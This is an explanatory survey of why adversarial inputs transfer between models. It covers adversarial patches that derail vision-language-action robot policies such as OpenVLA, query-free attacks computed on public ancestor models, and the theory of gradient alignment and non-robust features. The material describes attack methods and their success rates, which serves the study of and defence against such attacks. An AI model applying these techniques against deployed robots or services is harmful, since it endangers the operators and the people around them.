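# Why adversarial inputs transfer between AI models, and whether robot policies share the same weaknesses

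## Adversarial inputs, attack transfer and how robot policies are built

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Attackers usually make one by taking a single model whose internals they can inspect and searching for the change that worsens its output most. The altered input often makes other models fail too, including models the attacker never had access to. Researchers call this attack transfer. They first studied it in models that label images, and more recently in models that control robots. Developers build many of these robot models from the same few public components.

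In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed that an attack can transfer between robot models. They computed a small square pattern to disrupt OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They then placed the pattern in the camera view of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA trained with a different recipe. This cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in simulation from 98.25% to 5.75%, although they had used nothing from OpenVLA-OFT to compute the pattern. The same method had much less effect on π0, a robot model with different components and training data, lowering its success rate only from 92% to 86%.

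### Perturbations, patches and access

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake even though it still resembles a valid input to a human. Without a condition like this, anyone could change a model's answer by swapping in a different image. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. When the changes are spread over the whole image, the budget is usually a maximum change per pixel. The attacker adds a pattern δ to the image x, and each entry of δ must stay between −ε and ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 2/255 is invisible, while a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white.

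An adversarial patch has a budget of another kind. Its colours can be anything, but it may cover only a small part of the view. Lu and colleagues used a square of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. The same size appears in the work of Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, where VLM stands for vision-language model, a model that takes in images and text and produces text. In symbols, the patched image is

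x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(δ),

where M is a mask equal to 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and T rotates and skews the patch as a change of viewpoint would. Patches suit attacks on robots because a person could print one and leave it on a table, whereas altering every pixel requires control of the camera feed. A robot's view also changes at every step, so a useful patch has to be universal, with one pattern that works on many inputs.

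An untargeted attack pushes a model's output as far as possible from what it would have been, and any error counts as success. A targeted attack pulls the output towards something the attacker has chosen, which for a robot means a particular movement. The patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, are designed to drive the policy towards a specified action whenever the patch is visible. Lu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which succeed more easily because a robot can fail at a task in many ways. Some of these failures take no skill to cause, which matters when interpreting the results.

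The surrogate is the model on which the attacker computes the attack, and the victim is the model on which the attacker then tries it. An attack is white-box when the two are the same model and the attacker can read its parameters and gradients (the gradients show how the output responds to each small change in the input). An attack without that access is traditionally called black-box, whether or not the attacker can send the victim inputs and see the answers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" when the attacker can do this, and "black-box" only when the attacker has no contact with the victim at all.

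### The discovery of transfer

Researchers discovered transfer at the same time as adversarial inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to images made classifiers mislabel them. The same altered images often fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate part of the data. Random noise of the same strength caused fewer errors. The weakness was therefore neither an accident of one network's training nor ordinary sensitivity to bad images.

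In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits, including neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression, a simple linear method. More than 94% of adversarial inputs transferred between logistic regression models trained on separate data, compared with at least 49% between neural networks. Adversarial inputs also transferred between different kinds of model, but unevenly. A decision tree mislabelled 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, while the neural network never mislabelled more than 38.27% of the altered digits, whichever model they were made to fool.

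They then attacked two commercial services, run by Amazon and Google, that trained classifiers for customers. Their method was to send the service 800 queries, train a surrogate of their own on the answers, and compute the attack on the surrogate. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the resulting images and Google's 88.94%, where both had been about 92% accurate on clean digits. These are high numbers from an easy setting. The budget was the large one of 0.3 per pixel, and Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression, the same kind as the surrogate that did best with so few queries. Still, the experiment established why transfer matters in practice: keeping a model's parameters secret does not protect it if an attacker can obtain something similar enough. (The word has nothing to do with transfer learning, in which a model trained on one task gives another a head start.)

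Public pretrained models make attacks easier still. Papernot and colleagues had to query the victim to build their surrogate. Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only which public model a robot policy was built from, downloads that model, and computes the patch on it. This attacker sends the victim no queries, so an operator can't detect the attack by watching for suspicious ones.

### From camera image to motor command

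Whether an attack transfers from one robot policy to another depends partly on which part of the policy it disrupts. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical design with four stages.

A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels goes first to the vision encoder, which cuts it into a 16-by-16 grid of small squares and computes a long list of numbers for each. (The literature calls these squares patches too. They are unrelated to adversarial patches.) These numbers are the model's representation of the image. OpenVLA runs two public encoders side by side and joins their outputs. One is SigLIP, which supplies information about what things are, and the other is DINOv2, which is better on where they are. Next comes the projector, a small network that converts the encoder's numbers into the format a language model accepts, so that each square of the image becomes something like a word. The language model, in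 this case Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, receives these image "words" together with the written instruction and processes the two jointly. Last, the action head turns the result into motion. Lu and colleagues write the whole chain as

action = f_act( f_llm( [ f_prj( f_v(image) ), instruction ] ) ),

with one function for each stage. A disturbance in the encoder passes through everything after it.

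An attack can exploit the vision encoder even when its objective is to change the policy's predicted actions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examines an adversarial patch designed to push those actions off course, which transfers from a public VLA to policies fine-tuned from it. The patch made the vision encoder produce features resembling those of a robot, as if a second arm had appeared in the scene.

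OpenVLA's action head is barely separate from its language model. Each action consists of seven numbers that specify the change in the hand's position, the change in its orientation, and the state of the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, so a number that ranges from −1 to 1 gets bins about 0.008 wide. They reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to represent the bins. The language model generates an action the same way it generates a sentence, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A lookup then converts the tokens back into numbers. OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on a single consumer graphics card.

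The developers started from Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that already combined these encoders with Llama 2, and fine-tuned it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. In this report's terms, Prismatic-7B is OpenVLA's ancestor model. The developers also updated the vision encoder, which proved crucial for good robot performance, so OpenVLA's encoder is derived from the public one but not identical to it.

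Other policies generate actions by flow matching. Here a separate network starts from random noise in the shape of a whole short trajectory and refines it over several steps. At each step the network computes a direction v from the current draft a, the stage t of the process and the observation o, and the draft moves a little way along it:

a ← a + h · v(a, t, o),

where h is the step size. After the last step the draft is the motion the robot carries out. π0 and its successor π0.5 work in this way. The two designs differ in that a token is a choice among 256 fixed options and comes after the previous token, while flow matching adjusts all the numbers of the trajectory together on a continuous scale. Pang and colleagues suggest that the repeated refinement smooths out disturbances from the image, a claim that needs its own tests.

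A world action model also learns to predict how the scene will change, and the policy uses this prediction along with the current image. In principle, this could help an attacker, because a patch might corrupt the prediction as well as the reading of the current image. It could also hinder an attacker, because the prediction might supply information that the patch cannot affect.

### LIBERO and closed-loop evaluation

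Most of the robot experiments take place in a simulator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, to study how robots keep learning new skills. Researchers who attack robot policies have adopted it, and they normally use four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing the correct one of two identical bowls by its location. In the Object suite, each task has a different object to pick up and place. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their layout fixed and varies what the robot should do with them. The Long suite has tasks that require a longer sequence of movements.

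Each run is scored as either a success or a failure, with no partial credit. A task has a list of logical conditions, such as In(A, B) for one object lying inside another, and the run ends in success when all of them hold. It fails if this doesn't happen within a set number of steps. Pang and colleagues used limits ranging from 220 steps for Spatial to 520 for Long.

Evaluation of this kind is closed-loop. The simulator draws an image, the policy returns an action, the arm moves, and the next image shows the result. In an open-loop test, the researcher feeds the policy recorded images and measures how much a patch changes its outputs, but those outputs do not affect later images. The patch's effect can be smaller or larger in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop one. The policy may recover from a bad movement because the next image shows that the hand is in the wrong place, or a small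 error may move the arm into a position that never occurred in training and lead to larger errors.

Pang and colleagues report both open-loop and closed-loop results for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, comparing a patch optimised on Prismatic-7B with a patch of random noise. In open loop, they scored how similar the policy's actions stayed to those on clean images. The scores were 0.48 for the optimised patch and 0.52 for the noise. Converted back into distances, this means the optimised patch displaced single actions by roughly a tenth more. In closed loop, the policy succeeded 39.0% of the time with the optimised patch and 66.2% with the noise. The natural explanation is that errors accumulate over many steps, though an average over all steps can also hide large errors at a few decisive moments, such as when the gripper closes. Either way, open-loop scores are a poor guide to how often a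 robot will fail.

Success rates are less precise when they come from fewer runs. Lu and colleagues ran each task 10 times, or 100 runs per suite, so each suite's success rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way. Pang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 runs per suite, which reduces the uncertainty to about 4 points.

### How to read a transfer result

An adversarial patch harms performance in two ways. Its pattern exploits the model, and, like any sticker, it covers part of the scene and adds clutter. To separate these effects, researchers use a random-patch control, which is an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same position. A study needs to report the success rate without a patch, with a random patch, and with the optimised patch, because only the difference between the last two is evidence of adversarial transfer.

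Experiments by Pang and colleagues show how much the control changes the conclusion. They optimised the patch used against OpenVLA and UniVLA on Prismatic-7B, the ancestor of both policies, and the patches used against π0.5 on its ancestor, PaliGemma-3B. The table gives success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Gap between the patches |
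|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75% | 48.98% | 33.20% | 15.78 points |
| UniVLA | 93.08% | 67.55% | 45.95% | 21.60 points |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% | 1.0 point |

Random noise alone accounted for about 20 of the roughly 36 points OpenVLA lost, so more than half of the drop was not due to transfer. The one-point gap on π0.5 is too small to count as an effect.

The effect of a control patch depends on its texture and even more on its position. Pang and colleagues also tried a plain grey patch, which covers the scene without adding texture. It lowered OpenVLA's success to 48.15%, as much as the noise did, but UniVLA succeeded more often with the grey patch (74.35%) than with the noise (67.55%). In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, a noise patch lowered OpenVLA's average success only from 76.5% to 71.7%. They had fixed the patch's position in each suite so that it would not hide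 any objects, while Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random. A control borrowed from another paper can therefore be wrong by 15 points.

Lu and colleagues tested a random patch as a control for their white-box attack on OpenVLA, but not for the transfer to OpenVLA-OFT, so we don't know exactly how much of the transferred patch's effect is adversarial. The adversarial part must still be large. In the same table, patches of the same size optimised with older methods left OpenVLA-OFT with success rates between 41.25% and 69.25%. Merely covering part of the view would hardly do more harm than the weakest of these, and their new patch lowered the success rate to 5.75%, more than 60 points further. The same argument doesn't work for π0, where success fell from 92% to 86%, because clutter might explain the whole drop.

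Papers also report their results in different units. A failure rate is simply 100% minus the success rate. An attack success rate is often relative, the share of the original successes that the attack removes:

relative attack success = (clean success − attacked success) / clean success.

The success rate under attack equals the clean success rate multiplied by one minus the relative attack success. For OpenVLA in the table, relative attack success is (68.75 − 33.20) / 68.75, or 51.7%, and for UniVLA it is 50.6%. OpenVLA looks much weaker if we compare failure rates under attack, which are 66.8% for OpenVLA and 54.1% for UniVLA, but OpenVLA failed in almost a third of its runs with no patch. UniVLA looks weaker if we compare the drop in percentage points, because it had more successes to lose. If the random-patch success rate replaces the clean rate in the formula, the result is the same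 for both policies, with the optimised patch removing 32% of the successes that remained under random noise.

Some papers instead use "attack success rate" to mean the plain failure rate. A reported 90% then means that the policy succeeds 10% of the time under attack. Under the relative definition, the same 90% means 8% success for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time without a patch. The difference grows as the clean success rate falls, and readers can't convert the relative figure without knowing that rate.

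## Aligned gradients and overlapping decision boundaries

The first explanation of attack transfer was geometric. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is 150,528 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. An attack pushes the point across a boundary. If moving the point in the same directions increases both models' error, or if their boundaries run close together, a push that fools one model will often fool the other.

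### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier speculation had blamed the opposite, an extreme irregularity that would leave wrong answers scattered in tiny pockets. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score changes by

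w · ε sign(w) = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The change to any single value never exceeds ε, but the total grows with n. For a 224-by-224 colour image and an invisible ε of 2/255, the score moves by about 1,180 times the average weight. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the score typically moves by only about 3 times the average weight. This is why random noise does so little harm.

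Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, using a single-step attack that adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the input. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a deep network got 89.4% wrong. Errors persisted over a wide range of step lengths in the same direction. They therefore fill broad regions, so a second model can go wrong in the same place without matching the first exactly.

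Different models also often give an adversarial input the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on that task. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network. When a linear classifier also got an image wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

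Taken strictly, the linear explanation is wrong. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at bends, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more bends than a path in a random direction. A looser version can still hold, because many slight bends may leave the overall slope nearly unchanged, and an attack only needs the model's error to keep rising along the path.

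### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the geometric idea into a formula. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Call the surrogate's gradient g_s and the victim's g_v. An attacker who may move the image a distance ε goes straight along the surrogate's gradient:

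δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖.

For a small step, the victim's loss rises by approximately the product of this step with the victim's own gradient:

rise in the victim's loss ≈ δ · g_v = ε · ‖g_v‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the attacker had the victim's gradient, the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that carries over.

Suppose an input has only two values, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), and the attack takes a step of length ε = 0.5 along that gradient. The gradient has length 5, so the step is (0.3, 0.4), and the surrogate's loss rises by 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5. If the victim's gradient is (4, 3), its loss rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, which is 96% of the effect on the surrogate and matches the cosine of 0.96 between the two gradients. If the victim's gradient is (4, −3), the two terms cancel and its loss doesn't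 rise, even though this victim is just as sensitive as the first.

Random directions are often well aligned in two dimensions but almost never in 150,528, where the typical cosine between them is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 between two models' gradients is nearly 40 times that. It is still only a tenth of the cosine for perfect alignment, so the attacker needs a step ten times as long to do the same damage as a white-box attack.

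Demontis and colleagues identified three factors that govern transfer. The size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient are both in the formula. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when someone retrains the model on a different sample of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker finds a weakness peculiar to that one surrogate.

They tested these factors on classifiers that distinguished the digit 8 from the digit 9, training victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. They measured how closely each surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's on unaltered images. The better the alignment, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack on the same victim. They also varied regularisation, a training penalty that favours simpler functions. Among models of the same type, the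 more heavily regularised ones had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. These models also made better surrogates, because their losses were more stable. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors.

The formula doesn't cover one of their victim models, the random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and so has no gradient to align with. Small attacks computed on other models still fooled the forests that classified digits. One tree's answer depended on whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A decision tree was also the easiest model to fool in Papernot and colleagues' experiments. Gradients help predict whether an input will cross a decision boundary, but a model can have boundaries without having useful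 gradients.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient is the most harmful direction, but not the only harmful one. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would each fool a model. The squared cosines between the gradient and any such set of directions add up to at most 1. If each direction needs a cosine of at least α to fool the model, there can be at most 1/α² of them. When α is 0.2, the limit is 25.

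On handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, a small neural network had an average of 44.28 such directions, of which 24.87 also fooled a second network. A random mixture of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The 24.87 average is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions for the shared adversarial subspace, but the number depends heavily on the models. Between two convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred. The perturbation budget was also large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

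Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far an image had to move before each model's prediction changed. They moved images towards an adversarial input, a real image with another label, and random points that the model labelled differently. In most cases, two models' boundaries lay closer to each other than to the image. For one pair of networks, the first boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap to the second averaged 0.32. Adversarial training, a defence that retrains a network on adversarial inputs with the correct labels, increased the gap only to 0.63 when they applied it to the second network. An attack that can move an image by 5 goes well past both boundaries.

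Two accurate but fragile models don't always share their weaknesses, and Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which they don't. They trained two models to tell 3s from 7s, one linear and one quadratic (it can also use products of pairs of pixels). Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then marked two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s (both positive or both negative).

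The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, and the quadratic model learned to rely on it. The linear model couldn't use the product, because each pixel alone was positive as often as negative in both digits, so it kept using the digit's shape. A small change could still fool either model, but the attack on the quadratic model changed only the centre pixels, while the attack on the linear model changed the rest of the image. Neither attack transferred, and an attacker had to make both changes at once to fool both models. The data are artificial, but they show that two models can learn the same task from the same images and both be fragile without sharing a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

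### Large networks and targeted attacks

Digits are a favourable case for a linear explanation. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five large networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, and they described the gradients as almost orthogonal. Even so, when images that the networks had labelled correctly were moved a single step along one network's gradient, the others labelled only 7% to 25% of them correctly. With random noise of about the same strength, they labelled 67% to 86% correctly.

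The small cosines are only a limited problem for the geometric account. They are 4 to 16 times the typical value for random directions, and they are averages over 100 images, where chance alignments would largely cancel. The attacks were also strong, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. At a cosine of 0.02, the component of that change along the victim's own gradient has a strength of about 0.5. This is not negligible, because white-box attacks with a strength of only 1.2 to 1.6 fooled these networks on every image. Those weak attacks did not transfer, and other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly.

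This arithmetic assumes that a network's gradient stays the same over a long step, but the gradient changes. Liu and colleagues moved an image backwards along one network's gradient, which should have made the right answer more secure. The image still left the region where it was labelled correctly much sooner than when it moved in a random direction. They therefore mapped the decision boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish, using a flat slice through image space that contained one network's gradient and a random direction. In that slice, the regions where the five networks recognised the fish nearly coincided.

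Outside those regions, the networks gave the altered photograph different labels. This is why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct region, whose edge is largely the same across networks, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region of one chosen label, and each network arranges those regions differently. When Liu and colleagues computed targeted attacks on one network, the others gave the chosen label for at most 4% of images. They also found no more than 21 labels in the slice for any network, so moving within it can't reach most targets. Even when the same untargeted attack fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases.

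Targeted attacks transferred much more often when they were computed on several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues optimised each attack on four networks together and tried it on a fifth, which gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network was the fifth. These attacks were stronger, but single-surrogate attacks of the same strength reached only 5%. Using several surrogates favours changes to the image that don't depend on the quirks of any one network.

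### Training networks to disagree

Correlations between alignment and transfer do not show whether one causes the other. A better test is to change the alignment and see whether transfer also changes. Researchers have done this with ensembles, groups of networks that answer together, because an attack has to fool several members to change the joint answer.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained an ensemble with a penalty that grows when its members' gradients point the same way. They reported that the members' adversarial subspaces overlapped less and that the ensemble was more robust. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also found that ensembles with less aligned gradients tended to be more robust.

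Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, measured how often attacks transferred between members of three-network ensembles. They trained the ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked each member with a budget of about 8/255. With the gradient penalty of Kariyappa and Qureshi, more than 80% of successful attacks still transferred between two of the three networks. With another diversity method, which varies how the members rank the wrong labels, 60% to 70% transferred.

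Their own method brought the figure down to between 3% and 6%. It takes two photographs, say of a car and a cat, and an optimiser alters the car photograph slightly until it produces nearly the same internal values in one network as the cat does. To a person it still looks like a car, and the other networks are trained to label it "car". The networks take turns, so each learns to avoid the others' weaknesses. Each network remained vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at it, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell. Networks with the same design and training data can therefore have largely separate weaknesses.

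The comparison doesn't show that features matter and gradients don't. Yang and colleagues in effect trained each network on attacks computed on the others, so their method reduces transfer almost by definition. They also didn't report how much the gradient penalty had reduced the cosines in the ensemble they tested.

*TRS* (2021) offers a better explanation of why the gradient penalty fell short. If the decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can lie next to each other even though the gradients are perpendicular at almost every point. The missing condition is smoothness, where a model is β-smooth if moving an image a distance d changes the gradient by no more than β · d. For such a model, the formula for the rise in loss is off by at most β · ε²/2. In the example with the gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3), the formula gave no rise in the victim's loss. With ε = 0.5, the loss can in fact rise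 by up to 0.125 if β = 1 and by up to 2 if β = 16, which is almost as much as for the well-aligned victim. The paper proves lower and upper limits on the probability of transfer that depend on both alignment and smoothness. These limits use the lowest and highest alignment over all possible inputs, so they are probably loose for real networks.

In the paper, the researchers trained some ensembles for perpendicular gradients alone and others for both perpendicular gradients and smoothness. They then attacked each ensemble as a whole, with full access to its parameters. The table shows how often the ensembles were correct under attack.

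| Attack on the whole ensemble | Perpendicular gradients only | Perpendicular gradients and smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 50 steps, ε = 0.1 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one step, ε = 0.02 | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | 0.0% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with perpendicular gradients alone did better against a single-step attack but failed completely against a weaker attack that recalculated the gradient at each step. We would expect this if training had changed the gradients at the original images but left the boundaries close by. However, these results are not transfer rates. *TRS* reports less transfer between the members, but the smoothness term also shrinks each network's gradients, which makes every member harder to fool on its own. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the first of Demontis and colleagues' factors rather than from diversity.

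An attacker can also deliberately reduce transfer. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used full access to two models to search for inputs that raise one model's loss while keeping the other's low. On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks on the network ResNet50 also fooled a second network, VGG16, 74.78% of the time. The new attacks fooled VGG16 only 1.24% of the time, while their success rate on ResNet50 was 99.55%, compared with 99.61% for the ordinary attacks.

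According to the formula, an attacker should be able to spare a second model while losing little of the effect on the first, unless the two are very closely aligned. The attacker can remove the part of the step that lies along the second model's gradient, which leaves √(1 − cos²θ) of the effect on the first. At the cosine of 0.96 from the example, 28% of the effect remains, compared with 99.5% at a cosine of 0.1. Models can therefore share enough weaknesses for ordinary attacks to transfer and still have many that they don't share.

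### Does alignment explain transfer or restate it?

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that decision boundaries alone determine transfer. An altered image transfers if and only if one of the victim model's boundaries separates it from the original. This is true, but it nearly restates what it means for a model to be fooled. Closeness between two models' boundaries therefore explains little about transfer unless someone can measure that closeness separately or say where it comes from.

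Gradient alignment can be measured without running an attack. Demontis and colleagues measured it on unaltered images and found that it predicted which surrogate models would produce attacks that transfer. The prediction failed for models with jagged decision boundaries and for models without gradients. Alignment explains how attacks transfer between simple, smooth models, but it is only a rough guide for large networks and long steps.

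Recent theory has refined this account but doesn't explain why the models are similar. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats surrogates and victims as samples from two populations of models. It proves that an attack that works across the surrogates will also work on the victims, up to a limit set by how differently the two populations respond to adversarial inputs. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives a similar bound for a single surrogate and victim. This bound depends mainly on how flat the surrogate's loss is around the altered image and on the largest difference between the two models' losses nearby. An attacker can control flatness, which helps for the same reason that stable surrogates did in Demontis and colleagues' experiments. But both bounds also depend on how differently the models respond to adversarial inputs,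 which is very nearly what we wanted to explain.

A theorem from October 2026 has the same gap. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) is about targeted attacks on commercial models that take in images and text. It proves that, after a single step, one way of matching image features gives a stronger attack on the victim than another. The proof assumes that the victim's gradient is smooth and that a particular relation holds between the two models' gradients.

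The training data are an obvious possible cause of the alignment. Tramèr and colleagues attacked digit classifiers without using a surrogate model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and used it to shift each digit towards the other class. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network. All three were sensitive to a direction computed from the images alone. A convolutional network fell only from 99.9% to 76%, so the difference in averages can't be the whole cause. Models may also learn the same subtler patterns in the data, which predict the label but which a tiny change to the input can reverse.

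## Features that different models learn from the same data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary image datasets contain many patterns that predict the label but that people can't see, and that these patterns explain much of attack transfer. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so any pattern that predicts the label helps. Networks trained on similar images tend to pick up the same patterns, and a change that reverses one of them misleads every network that relies on it. If this is right, two networks' gradients align because the networks use the same information.

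### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions are for a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the perturbation budget Δ allows:

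E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ lowered to 0. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the worst allowed change lowers it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the worst change lowers it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong label. A feature can therefore be robust under a small budget but not under a larger one.

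Fine detail may be one feature that different models learn from the same data. Zhang and colleagues describe the hypothesis that networks learn to use rapid variations between neighbouring pixels, which people barely notice, because these variations correlate with what an image shows. This can't be the whole explanation, because other studies in their survey found that networks are also vulnerable to smooth, gradual changes across an image.

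To test whether the data matter, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and kept the training method the same. For each original image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same internal values in a network made robust by adversarial training. They gave the new image the original's label. In the new dataset, patterns that the robust network ignored no longer predicted the label. An ordinary network trained on these images did well on unmodified test images and kept some of its accuracy under attack. When they repeated the procedure with internal values from a non-robust network, the network trained on the new images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

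Later tests weakened this part of the evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built similar "robust" datasets from CIFAR-10, trained networks on them with four different objectives, and attacked the networks with a more reliable method, using perturbations of up to 4/255. The lowest accuracy under attack was 0.23% or 1.16%, depending on which robust network had supplied the features. Filtering the data does not make a network robust in general, so the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

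### Training on wrong labels

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether the changes that fool a network contain real information about the label. It has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on ordinary images.
2. Pick a target label for each training image and alter the image slightly until the classifier gives that label.
3. Replace the correct label with the target. A photograph that still looks like a cat may now have the label "deer".
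4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered and relabelled images alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the alterations had a total length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per colour value on average. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers made one version with random target labels and another with a fixed rule that gives every image in a class the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

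| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. It labels every cat "deer", for example, so a network that learns what cats look like will call ordinary cats deer. The network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must therefore have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

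The 43.7% under the fixed rule is better evidence than the 63.3% with random targets, because robust features can account for part of the random-target result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, a response published by the online journal Distill, calculated that they explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88% on the random-target data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate how this can happen with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature useless, but an attack that can move it by 0.1 towards the target label restores a faint correlation that a network can learn from. Under the fixed rule, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so a network that relies on this feature learns the wrong association.

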